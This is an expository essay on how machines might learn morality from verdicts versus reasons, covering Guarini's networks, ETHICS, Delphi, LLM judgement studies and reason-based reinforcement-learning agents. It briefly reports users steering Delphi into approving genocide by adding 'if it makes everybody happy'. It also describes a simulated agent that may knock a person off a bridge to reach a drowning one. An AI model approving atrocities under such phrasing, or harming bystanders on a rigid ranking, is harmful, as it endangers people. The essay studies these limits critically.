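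To explain the mechanism, Churchland describes a small network that recognises emotions in faces. Each of its 4,096 input cells is connected to all 80 cells of a middle layer, which makes 327,680 connections. The final layer has one cell for each of five emotions. After training, a smiling face activates the cell for happiness, without any rule like "an upturned mouth means happy". He thinks moral perception works like this on a far larger scale, and that a person's moral character consists of the strengths of the connections in her brain.

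His evidence comes from creatures that behave well without being able to state a rule. An adult chimpanzee will scold a young one for stealing food from an infant, and may give the food back. A relative of his, Aunt Betty, lost all use of language after a stroke, but she could still comfort a crying child and share out pastries fairly. These cases are good evidence that much moral skill doesn't depend on putting rules into words at the time. They are weaker evidence about how that skill is learned, because Aunt Betty had talked about fairness for decades before her stroke.

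Andy Clark (2000), in *Word and Action*, accepted that know-how learned from examples supports human expertise, but argued that neither know-how without language nor rules without know-how can account for moral thought. In his reply, *Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition* (2000), Churchland called this "a step forward from which there should be no retreat" and agreed that moral talk extends and improves the brain's wordless skills. Clark responded in *Making Moral Space* (2000) that they still disagreed about the role of that talk and what moral progress is.

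In *Rules*, written some years later, Churchland still gives stated rules a small role, even in arguments. He says people who disagree about abortion may begin by quoting rules at each other, but they soon turn to whether an early fetus is more like a defenceless person or a cluster of cells. Each side is trying to get the other to use a different prototype. That seems right about many arguments, but it also supports Clark, since the two sides need words to persuade each other. Without language, the girl with the borrowed book might still see the injured cyclist as an emergency, but she couldn't tell her father that he had excused her brother for the same thing last week.

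### Jack, Jill and 57 units

Marcello Guarini, a philosopher, trained small networks to classify cases of killing and letting die as permissible or impermissible. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, described an introductory experiment with 22 training cases. In a permissible case, Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved, while in an impermissible one, he kills her and makes a lot of money. The network judged 38 further cases fairly well. However, such a network could become biased against Jack or Jill unless the training cases had both of them doing exactly the same things. The toy network that gave the ambulance half the credit for the cyclist's rescue made the same kind of mistake.

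In 2013, Guarini described a later network with 57 units that receives each case one phrase at a time. For "Jill kills Jack in self-defence", it first receives eight numbers that represent Jill, then eight for "kills", and so on. Twenty-four hidden units combine these numbers and send the result to a single output unit. The network also copies the hidden values into 24 memory units, which feed them back in with the next phrase, so by the end the hidden units reflect the whole case. The cases involve two people, two acts (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. The target output is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

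Guarini trained networks in two ways. In one, the target stayed at 0 until the network had received the entire case, and some networks never learned. In the other, the network had to classify the case as each phrase arrived, which worked much better. A running verdict gives more information than a final one, even though it contains no more reasons. If "Jill kills Jack" is wrong but becomes permissible when "in self-defence" arrives, the change shows which phrase made the difference.

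The 2013 network was trained on 59 cases and tested on 267 new ones. Guarini gives no overall score, but he does give results for cases based on a 1971 thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. She asked readers to imagine waking up attached to a violinist who will die unless he can use their kidneys for months. She compared this with pregnancy after rape, since in both cases force has made one life dependent on another. Guarini trained the network to treat letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing someone for the same reason as impermissible, using four examples of each. The network then judged 33 new cases of each, and all 66 verdicts followed the pattern.

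#### A map that nobody drew

After the network has read a case, the values of its 24 hidden units can be treated as a point in 24-dimensional space. Guarini used a statistical method to find the directions in which these points varied most. Permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the direction of greatest variation. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, relief of extreme suffering and freedom from an imposed burden moved it towards the permissible end.

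The network grouped similar cases together as a by-product of learning the verdicts, without being told which cases were alike. Adults rarely teach children which things are alike, and Guarini suggests that children may learn this in a similar way.

The network classified killing to escape an imposed burden as impermissible, even though by one measure, Mahalanobis distance, the case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. Mahalanobis distance takes into account how spread out a group is. A point four units from a group's centre counts as farther away if nearly all the group's members lie within one unit of the centre than if many lie four units out.

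In Guarini's explanation, the network weighs the same two considerations twice, with different results. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the connections into the hidden units give killing a weight of −2 and freedom from the burden a weight of +3, for a total of +1. The connections to the output might then give killing −4 and freedom +3, for a total of −1. Killing counts against the act and freedom counts in its favour both times, but which of them weighs more changes.

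Two further tests supported this. The network judged "Jack kills Jill" impermissible when given nothing else. When a meaningless blank replaced the act and was followed by freedom from an imposed burden, it judged the case permissible. So each feature seems to push the verdict in its own direction. Guarini notes that the network had never trained directly on cases that described only a killing, although judging cases phrase by phrase may have come close to that.

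#### Reasons it can't give

On this interpretation, the network contains something like reasons, because features of a case count for or against an act and can outweigh one another. But it can't state these reasons, since it outputs only a number, or use them to revise its verdicts. Some people who notice that abortion after rape resembles unplugging the violinist change their minds about one of the two. The network's hidden units also represent these cases similarly, but no part of the network can detect the similarity.

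The network also has trouble with new concepts. "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey" have no stated feature in common. Somebody who learns what autonomy is may suddenly see that both acts violate it, but the network would need further training on cases that mention autonomy. Guarini suggests that a separate system, which his network lacks, could turn the network's internal map into explicit reasons that a person or machine could examine.

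Guarini also helped the network a lot by deciding in advance which features of each case mattered and supplying them as inputs, such as "freedom from an imposed burden". From the verdicts, the network learned how much each consideration counts, but not which facts about Jack and Jill are considerations.

### Does morality without principles get any support?

Jonathan Dancy, who doubts that morality comes down to principles, suggested in 1999 that neural networks might show how people can learn right from wrong without them. In one sense they do, since Guarini's network learned to judge new cases even though the only rules anyone gave it were arithmetical ones for updating its weights.

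Guarini nevertheless thinks that the network counts against the more radical versions of Dancy's view. If killing-to-escape-a-burden contributed to the verdict only as an indivisible whole, learning about it wouldn't help the network classify killing for money. The network would have to store every combination separately and couldn't generalise. Dancy allows for this by accepting that a feature can count for or against an act by default, though the context may reverse or cancel this. Guarini replies with the case of a man stuck in the mouth of a cave with other people trapped behind him. They could get out by killing him, by gravely wounding him, or by asking him to try a bit harder to move. Suppose all three are permissible when nothing milder would work. Killing him still seems much more like wounding him than like asking him to move, which is easy to explain if killing still counts against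 an act even when something else outweighs it.

Guarini's earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, also asks whether people could put such standards into words. He calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough to use. He takes seriously the possibility that features have steady tendencies but the full list of things that strengthen, weaken or cancel them is too long for anyone to state, in which case both sides would be partly right.

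Guarini's network can't show which of them is right. Its training cases were already divided into separate features, and the verdicts fitted a pattern in which some considerations outweigh others, so it's hardly surprising that the network learned such a pattern. That is little evidence about whether people's moral judgements have the same structure, and Guarini warns that his findings may not hold for more complex networks.

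### ETHICS and Delphi

Language models removed the need to code each case by hand. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 labelled examples in ordinary English. The labels covered five kinds of question: whether an act was wrong, whether an excuse was reasonable, whether somebody deserved what they expected, which of two situations was better, and which character trait a person showed.

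Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on the labels. The best averaged about 71% on the ordinary test and 48% on a harder one made up of examples that had fooled other models. The scoring was strict, since in three of the five parts a model got credit only if it judged every example in a related group correctly. It isn't clear how much ethics the test required. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reader can answer many of the examples from individual words or from what is factually plausible.

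Delphi, a much larger attempt, followed later in 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million crowdworker judgements of everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021; journal version 2025). Delphi gave the correct judgement on 92.8% of examples it had not seen, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model of the time that had received no such training. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It also classed throwing a metal ball as dangerous and throwing a meatball as rude.

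The learner can also get from the last two answers, "dangerous" and "rude", a rough idea of what kind of wrong is involved, much as a small child can tell harm from inconvenience by tone of voice. Delphi's training was therefore not purely verdict feedback, though it was close.

Delphi was much less reliable once the public could choose the questions. People submitted more than four million queries to the online version, and some found that adding a condition such as "if it makes everybody happy" could make it approve of dreadful acts, including genocide. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it had pervasive biases and inconsistencies. Delphi had probably just learned that some phrases usually make an act sound better, which is true of most sentences crowdworkers write. If it had understood why saving a child excuses killing a bear, it shouldn't have treated "happy" as an excuse for genocide.

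Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the whole project in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They argued that a system trained on crowdworkers' opinions makes those opinions look like moral rulings, for which nobody is clearly accountable. Jiang and colleagues maintain that Delphi is descriptive, meaning it predicts people's judgements without settling what is right. They follow John Rawls, who wanted common opinion and moral theory to correct each other, and they present Delphi as a first step that supplies only the common opinion. They add that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, such as when they screen job applicants, so teaching them nothing about morality has risks too.

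The reply fairly describes how Delphi works, but it concedes a lot. Someone could study the father and learn to predict his "bad" and "fine" perfectly without having any opinion of her own about promises. High accuracy therefore can't show whether a learner judges for herself. Users could also understandably take the answer "it's wrong" as a judgement, because it reads very differently from "most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong".

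### Moral rewards in a simple game

In these studies the verdicts were labels on someone else's acts, but a model can also receive a numerical reward for its own. Tennant and colleagues, who favoured mixing written principles with learning, proposed turning moral theories into formulas that calculate this reward. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), they tried this on a small language model that repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma.

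In a typical version of the game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. A selfish player should therefore defect in any single round, whatever the other does. One of the moral rewards was utilitarian and added both players' points together:

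- both cooperate: 3 + 3 = 6
- one cooperates: 4 + 0 = 4
- neither cooperates: 1 + 1 = 2

Cooperating now always raises the reward by 2. Another reward, based on duty, penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated.

The researchers had a reason for each number, but the model received only the number. Both "make the total as large as possible" and "always cooperate" fit the utilitarian rewards perfectly, so we need a different game to tell them apart. For example, two people at a narrow door do best overall if one goes first and the other waits. If both have learned always to wait, neither will go through, whereas someone who cares about the total will look for a way to take turns.

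Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi found that the model could learn moral strategies from these rewards, and could unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to other games in which two players choose between two moves. That's encouraging, but all the games were small and had their payoffs laid out as numbers, which everyday moral choices usually don't.

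### The same verdict on different grounds

The general-purpose language models of 2026 can agree with people about everyday cases without being built for moral judgement, as Delphi was. Machidon and colleagues took 500 examples from ETHICS, leaving out those that seemed too shallow, and had three people judge each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict 88% to 89% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with one another.

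For three of the five parts of ETHICS, people and models also chose their grounds from a list. For acts they thought wrong, for example, they could choose one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect. To compare two answers, the researchers divided the number of principles that both contained by the number that appeared in either. If one answer has "harm" and "promises" and the other has "harm" and "respect", the overlap is 1/3. The average overlaps were:

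| Principles chosen for | Between people | Between leading models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday acts | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Machidon and colleagues conclude that agreement on verdicts can hide different moral grounds. The table supports this, but it also shows how little people agree with each other about those grounds. On average, a person shares only slightly more grounds with another person than with a language model. If different grounds alone showed that a model had failed to learn morality, most of the people in the study would have failed too.

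The models differ from people in a consistent direction. Across all the excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often (38% of their answers), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" most often (57%). In one example, a driver says he needn't pay a road toll because he stole the car. All the people and models rejected this excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant, which it is, since a stolen car uses the road as much as any other. Every model called it morally wrong, apparently in reaction to the theft.

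The models also seldom mentioned promises when they judged excuses, although keeping promises was the principle people chose most often, at 27%. In a case like the rainy Friday, a model might call the girl's behaviour wrong because it harmed her friend, while her father calls it wrong because she broke a promise. Their verdicts could differ if the friend had been away all weekend and never missed the book, because the girl would have broken her promise without harming her friend.

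The researchers don't treat these stated reasons as evidence of what produced the verdicts. Only five people took part, with a broadly Central European background, so the direction of the difference is more interesting than its exact size.

### When the story is told differently

A learner that judges for good reasons should also keep its verdict when nothing relevant changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 stories from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault. Four language models from 2024 and 2025 judged each story, then judged versions that told the same conflict differently.

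Small edits, such as changing the weather or adding a pointless sentence, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. Verdicts changed about as often when the same model was given the same story again (4% to 13% of stories). Changing the point of view, by telling the story in the third person or in the first person without the forum's usual language, changed 24.3% of the verdicts. Verdicts were most likely to change when a model had originally blamed nobody.

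van Nuenen and Sachdeva also added remarks by the narrator. If she reported that most people she had talked to thought she had overreacted, the models blamed her more. If she insisted that she had done nothing wrong, this often backfired, so they weren't simply agreeing with whoever told the story. Some of these remarks may be fair evidence, though. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" also led the models to blame the narrator more, and many people would think it should.

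The form of the question affected the verdicts most. When prompts varied in whether they asked for the verdict before or after the explanation, or in where they put the instructions, verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time. When the researchers also gave models the story without instructions, all three methods they compared produced the same verdict in just 35.7% of cases.

That last figure probably exaggerates the problem. Another language model had to sort the free-form replies into five categories, and when two people sorted a sample of them, they agreed on only about two-thirds. The test cases also included equal numbers of each main verdict, so many of them were difficult. People's judgements also depend on how someone tells the story, and newer models may be more consistent than these four. But the position of an instruction is irrelevant to a quarrel between friends, and a verdict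 that changes with the layout of the question is poor evidence that the model has weighed the considerations in the story.

### What the model had already read

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi from a language model with 11 billion weights that had already learned from a huge amount of web text and been trained further to answer commonsense questions. The web text contained an enormous number of other people's reasons, such as why they were angry with their sisters, why a politician should resign, or why it was all right to break a promise just this once. None of that text was feedback on anything Delphi had done.

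There are two explanations for why Delphi excused killing a bear to save a child. It may have learned from the verdicts that saving a life can justify killing an animal. Or it may have already learned to connect the two from the text, and learned from the verdicts only to use that connection when giving a moral judgement. Both explanations predict the same high score.

GPT-3's score of 60.2% doesn't settle the question. GPT-3 had also read a great deal, so its lower score suggests that training on verdicts added something useful, but that could have been a grasp of what matters morally or just practice in giving the answers that crowdworkers give. The two models also differed in ways besides their moral training. The same difficulty affects the language model that learned from rewards in games, because it had presumably read plenty of text about cooperation and fairness before its first round.

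Guarini's networks avoid this problem because they had no earlier training on text, but Guarini had already picked out the relevant features for them. Delphi had to find the features in ordinary sentences, though it had already been trained on text that discusses reasons. Neither result shows that a network can learn from verdicts alone which features matter and how they count.

To find out how much earlier training on text contributes, researchers could give the same verdicts to two networks with the same design, only one of which had that training. If only that network learned to handle new exceptions, the verdicts alone couldn't have been enough. But the other network would struggle even to understand the sentences, so its failure might have little to do with morality.

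A more informative test would use a consideration that no text has ever mentioned. Researchers could invent a society in which it's wrong to whistle beside a certain lake because the sound cracks the eggs of a sacred fish. They would train a language model only on verdicts about whistling there during and outside the breeding season, without mentioning the fish. Then they would ask about drumming, silent swimming, and whistling after the last egg had hatched. A model that had learned only a list of forbidden acts would have no verdict on drumming to copy. If the model condemned drumming but allowed silent swimming and whistling after the eggs had hatched, it would have inferred much of the reason from the verdicts alone.

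## How much more can a reason teach than a verdict?

A villager could have told the model about the sacred fish's eggs in a single sentence. The more explanations the model would otherwise have to consider, the more that sentence helps.

Suppose a child can notice ten features of an act, such as whether she had made a promise, whether anybody was hurt and whether it was raining. She knows that an act is wrong exactly when two particular features occur together, but she doesn't know which two. That leaves 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 candidate rules. As in Turing's guessing game, a verdict can at best halve the candidates, which gives her one bit of information. Five verdicts can tell apart at most 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 rules and six can tell apart at most 64, so in the worst case she needs at least six. If her father says, "That was wrong because you'd promised and you only stayed home for fun," he has told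 her which two features matter, and she needs no verdicts to work out the rule.

Picking one pair out of 45 takes about 5.5 bits, while a verdict carries at most one, so the father's reason contains more information. If each verdict carried a full bit, the reason would spare the child about five corrections, which is a useful but modest saving. The saving is far larger when each verdict carries much less than one bit.

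### A code with twenty digits

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, describe a learner that has to guess a code made of 0s and 1s. A twenty-digit code has 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 possibilities. If the teacher says only whether the whole code is right, each failure rules out one possibility, and an unlucky learner needs over a million tries. The first "wrong" gives the learner just over a millionth of a bit of information, because that answer was almost certain. If the teacher says which digits are wrong, the learner changes them and succeeds on the second try.

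Xu and colleagues also consider a problem with several steps, where the learner must get every step right. Here is what different kinds of feedback would mean for a problem with five steps and ten options for each:

| What the teacher says after each attempt | Attempts needed at worst |
|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | 100,000 |
| Which step was the first wrong one | 46 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | 6 |
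| What all the steps should have been | 2 |

With verdicts alone, a sixth step would multiply the first number by ten. It would add only nine attempts to the second number and one to the third.

The general theory measures how hard a problem is by the length of the longest series of acts in which the feedback on the earlier ones still leaves open how good the next one is. Xu and colleagues proved that if feedback lets the learner tell apart any two hypotheses that disagree about how good an act is, learning from that feedback is no harder by this measure than learning from rewards. In cases like the code, learning from feedback is exponentially easier.

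The proofs assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner can consider, and that for each hypothesis the learner can work out how good any act would be and whether the hypothesis fits what the teacher said. The teacher may make random slips, as long as no other hypothesis fits the teacher's remarks better on average than the truth does. These assumptions are reasonable for a code but hard for a moral learner to meet. A child who hears "that was disloyal" can use the remark only if she has some idea of what loyalty would have required.

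Xu and colleagues turned the theory into a method called HELiX. It keeps the hypotheses that still fit the feedback and takes any act that is best under all of them. If there is none, it picks the hypothesis that predicts the highest score and tries the act that is best under it. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposed the hypotheses and scored the acts. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, HELiX did better than having a model think of one hypothesis and act on it. Both approaches used feedback in words, so the experiment doesn't test whether words teach more than rewards.

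The corrections in the table show the learner what was wrong but not why, so none of them is a reason in the moral sense. Knowing what was wrong is enough for a code, which stays the same from one try to the next. But the girl will never face exactly the same Friday again. "You should have taken the book back" covers only one book, and she needs something that also applies to a telephone call or a birthday party.

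### Why a seahorse isn't a mammal

A reason can carry over to new cases by naming a feature they share. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, studied a simple version of this. In each round, the learner classifies a new case and names an earlier case it considers similar. If the answer is wrong, the teacher gives the right one and a feature that separates the two cases. In their example, the learner calls a seahorse a mammal because it resembles a horse, and the teacher replies that it's a fish because it lives in water.

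The same method can handle the broken promises. The learner starts with the rainy Friday, which was bad, and uses "bad" as its answer whenever it has no better rule. Then it hears about the girl who stopped for the cyclist, and the exchange goes as follows:

- The learner answers "bad, like the rainy Friday". The teacher says, "No, that was fine, because somebody was hurt." The learner stores a rule that breaking a promise is fine if somebody is hurt.
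- Some weeks later, the girl breaks a promise to watch two paramedics treat another cyclist. The learner answers "fine, like the first cyclist". The teacher says, "No, that was bad, because other people were already helping." The learner narrows its rule to cases where somebody is hurt and nobody else is helping.

Unlike the toy network that gave the ambulance half the credit, this learner knows which difference mattered, because the teacher has told it.

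Dasgupta and colleagues proved a limit on how many mistakes such a learner can make. They assumed that the cases fall into m groups, that all the cases in a group deserve the same answer, and that a single feature separates any two groups with different answers. They also assumed that the teacher always names such a feature. The learner then keeps at most one rule per group. Every mistake adds one condition to a rule, and no rule can have more than m conditions, because each new condition permanently excludes at least one group. The learner therefore makes at most m × m mistakes in total.

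The promises form three groups (trivial excuses, emergencies where the girl is needed, and emergencies where she isn't), so the limit is nine mistakes. The limit stays at nine even if the cases also differ in infinitely many other ways, such as the weather or the colour of the book. In a small trial with 101 animals and 21 yes-or-no features, the learner made 14 mistakes before its rules needed no further correction. A program chose the distinguishing features at random, and a person would probably have chosen better ones.

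#### One mistake or infinitely many

Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, found a case in which the gap between learning from reasons and learning from verdicts is as wide as it could be. In this case, one feature in an endless list of yes-or-no features determines the right answer. A learner that gets reasons can say "no" every time until it makes a mistake. The teacher then names the feature, and the learner makes no more mistakes.

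A learner that gets only verdicts may never stop making mistakes. However many verdicts it has heard, infinitely many features still fit them all, and an adversary could always find a case on which those features disagree. Either answer would fit the earlier verdicts, so whichever one the learner gives could be wrong.

This result depends on the list being endless and on the cases arriving in the worst possible order. With a million features, a learner could always choose the verdict implied by most of the features that still fit. Each mistake would then eliminate at least half of them, so the learner would make at most 19 mistakes. That's still many more than one, but a child could easily hear 19 corrections in a week.

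### "Good job" and "pink squares"

Real teachers use more than one kind of feedback. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs of people play a game in which one player steered a robot around a field of coloured shapes. The shapes were worth different numbers of points, and only the other player could see how many. After each of ten rounds, that player could send any messages they liked.

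Messages like "keep it up" appeared in 63% of the rounds. Teachers described what was valuable in 34%, as in "the light-blue squares are high valued", and said what the learner should have done in only 6%, as in "top left would have been better". They tended to begin with descriptions and switch to praise as the learners improved. This makes sense, because praise is more useful to a learner who already knows what to do.

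The researchers then built programs that learned from these messages. The best one scored as follows on new layouts, as a percentage of the highest possible score:

- 58% after learning from descriptions
- 50% after learning from praise and criticism
- 32% after learning from remarks about what the learner should have done

Descriptions worked best, but praise did nearly as well. One reason is that the programmers had already limited the program to rules about colours and shapes, so "good job" left a handful of possible explanations, as in the example with 45 rules, rather than a million. Remarks like "top left would have been better" probably did badly because they concerned one corner of one layout.

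The program also made an assumption about why its teachers mention some things and leave out others. If a teacher mentioned pink squares, the program lowered its rating of everything that teacher had not mentioned. This helped most with descriptions, so part of what the program learned from them came from this assumption.

Developers who train language models often turn a written criticism into a number and throw the words away. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, note that "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become 0.8. They instead trained a model on answers paired with criticisms, so that it learned which sort of answer attracts which sort of comment. A user can then ask for an answer that would earn the comment "correct, efficient and compact". In pilot experiments, this did as well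 as or better than strong methods that use numbers. The result is encouraging but falls far short of the exponential gains in the theory, which arise when a number carries almost no information. A score like 0.8 already carries quite a lot.

### An agent that acts on reasons

The learners so far use reasons to sort cases or earn points. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, designed an agent that keeps the reasons it hears and works out its duties from them. They took the logic from the philosopher John Horty, who treats a reason as a default rule, meaning one that holds unless something defeats it. Two such rules are enough for the cyclist:

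- Rule 1: if you have promised, keep the promise.
- Rule 2: if somebody is hurt, help.

The agent also has a list of facts, including which acts it can't combine, and possibly a ranking of the rules. To find its duties, it looks for a set of rules that it can consistently follow. A rule is *triggered* if its "if" part is true. It is *conflicted* if the agent can't obey it while following the rules in the set, and *defeated* if a higher-ranked triggered rule requires something incompatible. A rule is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. Horty calls a set *proper* if it contains all the binding rules and no others.

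On the rainy Friday only Rule 1 is triggered, so the agent has to return the book. On the second Friday both rules are triggered, and the girl can't both help the cyclist and reach her friend's house. If neither rule ranks higher, there are two proper sets, one containing only Rule 1 and the other only Rule 2, and the agent picks between them at random. If Rule 2 ranks higher, it defeats Rule 1, and the only proper set contains just Rule 2, so she has to help.

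The agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to get its errands done quickly. Before each step, a filter called a moral shield removes every move that doesn't fit the duties it has worked out. The agent then chooses among the remaining moves.

#### How the agent learns its rules

The agent begins with no moral rules. A "moral judge", which can be a person or a program, watches the agent and gives feedback only when it does something wrong. The judge then names the duty that the agent neglected and the reason for that duty. The agent adds the corresponding rule if it doesn't have it yet, and ranks that rule above all the rules it was following at the time.

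With the girl's father as the judge, an agent in her place would learn like this:

1. On the rainy Friday it has no rules, so it stays at home with the film. The father says, "You should have returned the book, because you promised." The agent adds Rule 1. It wasn't following any other rule, so there is nothing to rank.
2. On the second Friday it follows Rule 1 and cycles straight past the injured man. The father says, "You should have helped, because he was hurt." The agent adds Rule 2 and ranks it above Rule 1.
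3. The next time it has to choose between a promise and an injured person, it helps. It can also say why.

The agent has learned both considerations and how they rank from two corrections, whereas a model-free learner would have stored only two numbers.

The case with the paramedics is harder. The agent sees an injured cyclist, applies Rule 2 and stays, although two paramedics are already looking after him. If the father says, "You should have returned the book, because you promised," the agent ranks Rule 1 above Rule 2. But it has already ranked Rule 2 above Rule 1, and the published procedure adds rankings but never removes them, so it now holds both. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback for later work, but the father's feedback is consistent, because this case is an exception to the earlier ranking. The agent could handle both cases if its list of facts distinguished "hurt and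 alone" from "hurt and in good hands", because Rule 2 could then apply only to the first. But someone would have to add that distinction to the list, because the agent can't invent it.

A fixed ranking is also cruder than Ross's judgement that relieving distress was "more of a duty" in one particular case. An agent that always ranks helping above keeping promises would tend a grazed knee even if that meant breaking its most solemn promise.

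#### What the researchers built

The 2024 paper describes the design but contains no experiments. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, reports a first working version. The agent delivers parcels in a small simulated world where a narrow bridge joins two shores. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent can also knock people off the bridge by walking into them.

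Dargasz reports that the agent learned its reasons from case-by-case feedback and then acted on the duties it derived from them. She also compared this method with a popular alternative that gives the agent a separate reward for moral behaviour. She considers the results promising, although the tests also exposed limitations. The judge in these tests was a program with fixed rules, so the agent was recovering a theory that a programmer had already written down. It is still unknown how well the agent would learn from the remarks of ordinary people, who contradict themselves and leave things out.

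One of her examples shows how much depends on the ranking. An agent that has learned to rank rescuing people above not pushing them may knock somebody off the bridge to reach somebody who is drowning. Dargasz thinks this is arguably sound moral reasoning and so justifiable. Many of the people who wouldn't push the large man off the footbridge would disagree. The agent can state its reason, but that doesn't make the reason good enough. Dargasz also discusses the objection that the framework neglects consequences and how likely they are, which seems particularly serious in this case.

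### What the learner has to bring

A reason teaches a learner nothing if it uses a concept the learner lacks, and each of these learners started with the concepts it needed. The agent on the bridge received a list of the morally relevant facts in each situation and knew which moves would count as a rescue. The other program could learn from "pink squares" because its programmers had listed words for pink, including "magenta".

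A learner who has the concept must also be able to recognise it in a new case. "Somebody was hurt" is much easier to apply to a man lying in the road than to a friend who says in a slightly odd voice that she is fine. This problem never arises in the formal models, because every feature is plainly present or plainly absent.

The learner also has to trust the teacher, and trusting a reason is riskier than trusting a verdict. With ten yes-or-no features there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible cases. If the father gives the wrong verdict on one of them and the girl simply remembers it, she is wrong about that one case. But if he names two features as the reason, neither of them correct, and she believes him, she learns a wrong rule. Her rule and the correct one each condemn a quarter of all cases, but mostly different ones, so she will misjudge 384 cases, or three in eight.

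A learner that generalises from a wrong verdict can also make further mistakes, so the fair comparison is between a good learner taught with verdicts alone and a good learner also given reasons. Bar Oz and colleagues made this comparison for teachers who err a limited number of times, in the verdict, the reason or both. When a teacher who gives only verdicts errs often, a good learner makes only slightly more than one extra mistake per error. With reasons, each error can add about as many mistakes as the learner would make learning the whole subject from a perfect teacher. If the learner would make at most ten mistakes with a perfect teacher, five errors by the teacher can raise the total to somewhere between 53 and 65. This is the worst case, which the researchers constructed using a technique from cryptography. The reasons reveal nothing until the learner has collected enough of them, so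 the learner can't tell which ones are false until too late. In other problems, the teacher's errors do much less harm.

A learner can protect itself from a teacher's mistakes by being slower to accept the teacher's reasons. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) drops the assumption that the teacher is always right. Its learner narrows a rule only after hearing the same distinction more often than mistakes could explain, and it deletes rules that have collected too many conditions. If the father once says that a promise didn't count because the book had a blue cover, this learner waits to see if he repeats it. But such caution can mean more mistakes. With three groups of cases, the learner is guaranteed to make at most 12 mistakes with a perfect teacher and at most 28 with one who gets a single case wrong.

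### Wouldn't enough verdicts do the same?

A sceptic could say that all this shows only that learning from verdicts is slow, and that the girl will end up with the same rule if she gets enough verdicts on well-chosen cases.

This is sometimes right. In the example with ten features and 45 pairs, the father could list the features in a row and describe an act with only the first seven. If he calls it wrong, both members of the pair are among those seven, and if he calls it fine, at least one is among the last three. If he chooses each case based on the previous answers, he can always reveal the pair in eight verdicts or fewer. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that learners who choose which cases to ask about sometimes need far fewer verdicts than those who take cases as they come.

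But choosing the cases well isn't always possible. No order of guesses helps with the twenty-digit code, because each failure rules out only one code. Twenty verdicts would be enough if the learner could ask about one digit at a time, but then the teacher would be telling it which digits are wrong, as the richer feedback did. In real life, the father can't arrange for a cyclist to fall off on a dry day when his daughter has promised nothing. He could invent such cases, but describing eight of them would take much longer than giving his reason.

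Even when the verdicts contain enough information, the learner may not be able to work out the rule from them. Many everyday rules have the form "A and B, or C and D", known as disjunctive normal form. An example is "it's fine if somebody is hurt and nobody is helping, or if your friend has let you off and doesn't need the book". Dasgupta and colleagues point out that learning such rules from verdicts alone is computationally intractable under the standard set-up. Their learner does it quickly with the help of named features, as long as single features separate the groups of cases. For this kind of rule, a reason also saves the learner a search that could take far too long.

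A reviewer of the seahorse paper worried that its method seemed to shift the entire effort to the user, who acts as the teacher, according to a review published by NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper. In a later version of the review, written after hearing from the researchers, the reviewer still found the learner too passive but agreed that naming a feature isn't much harder than giving a verdict. A father who has decided that his daughter was wrong to stay at home has usually noticed why, so naming the reason takes him little extra effort.

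Finally, a learner can't use verdicts to separate two reasons that always occur together in the cases she meets, however many verdicts she gets. If every promise the girl breaks while she's growing up lets somebody down, she can't learn from her father's verdicts whether he minds the broken promise or the harm. She may need to know when she is thirty and a friend she made a promise to has died, so that breaking it would no longer let the friend down.

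## Does explaining values to a language model change how it acts?

Language models can end up in the girl's position too. Suppose a model learns from examples to prefer cream cheese to Brie. Cream cheese is both cheaper and more American, so the examples don't show which of these matters, or whether the preference applies only to cheese. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this case in *Model Spec Midtraining* to test whether a model that has already read the reasons learns something different from the same examples.

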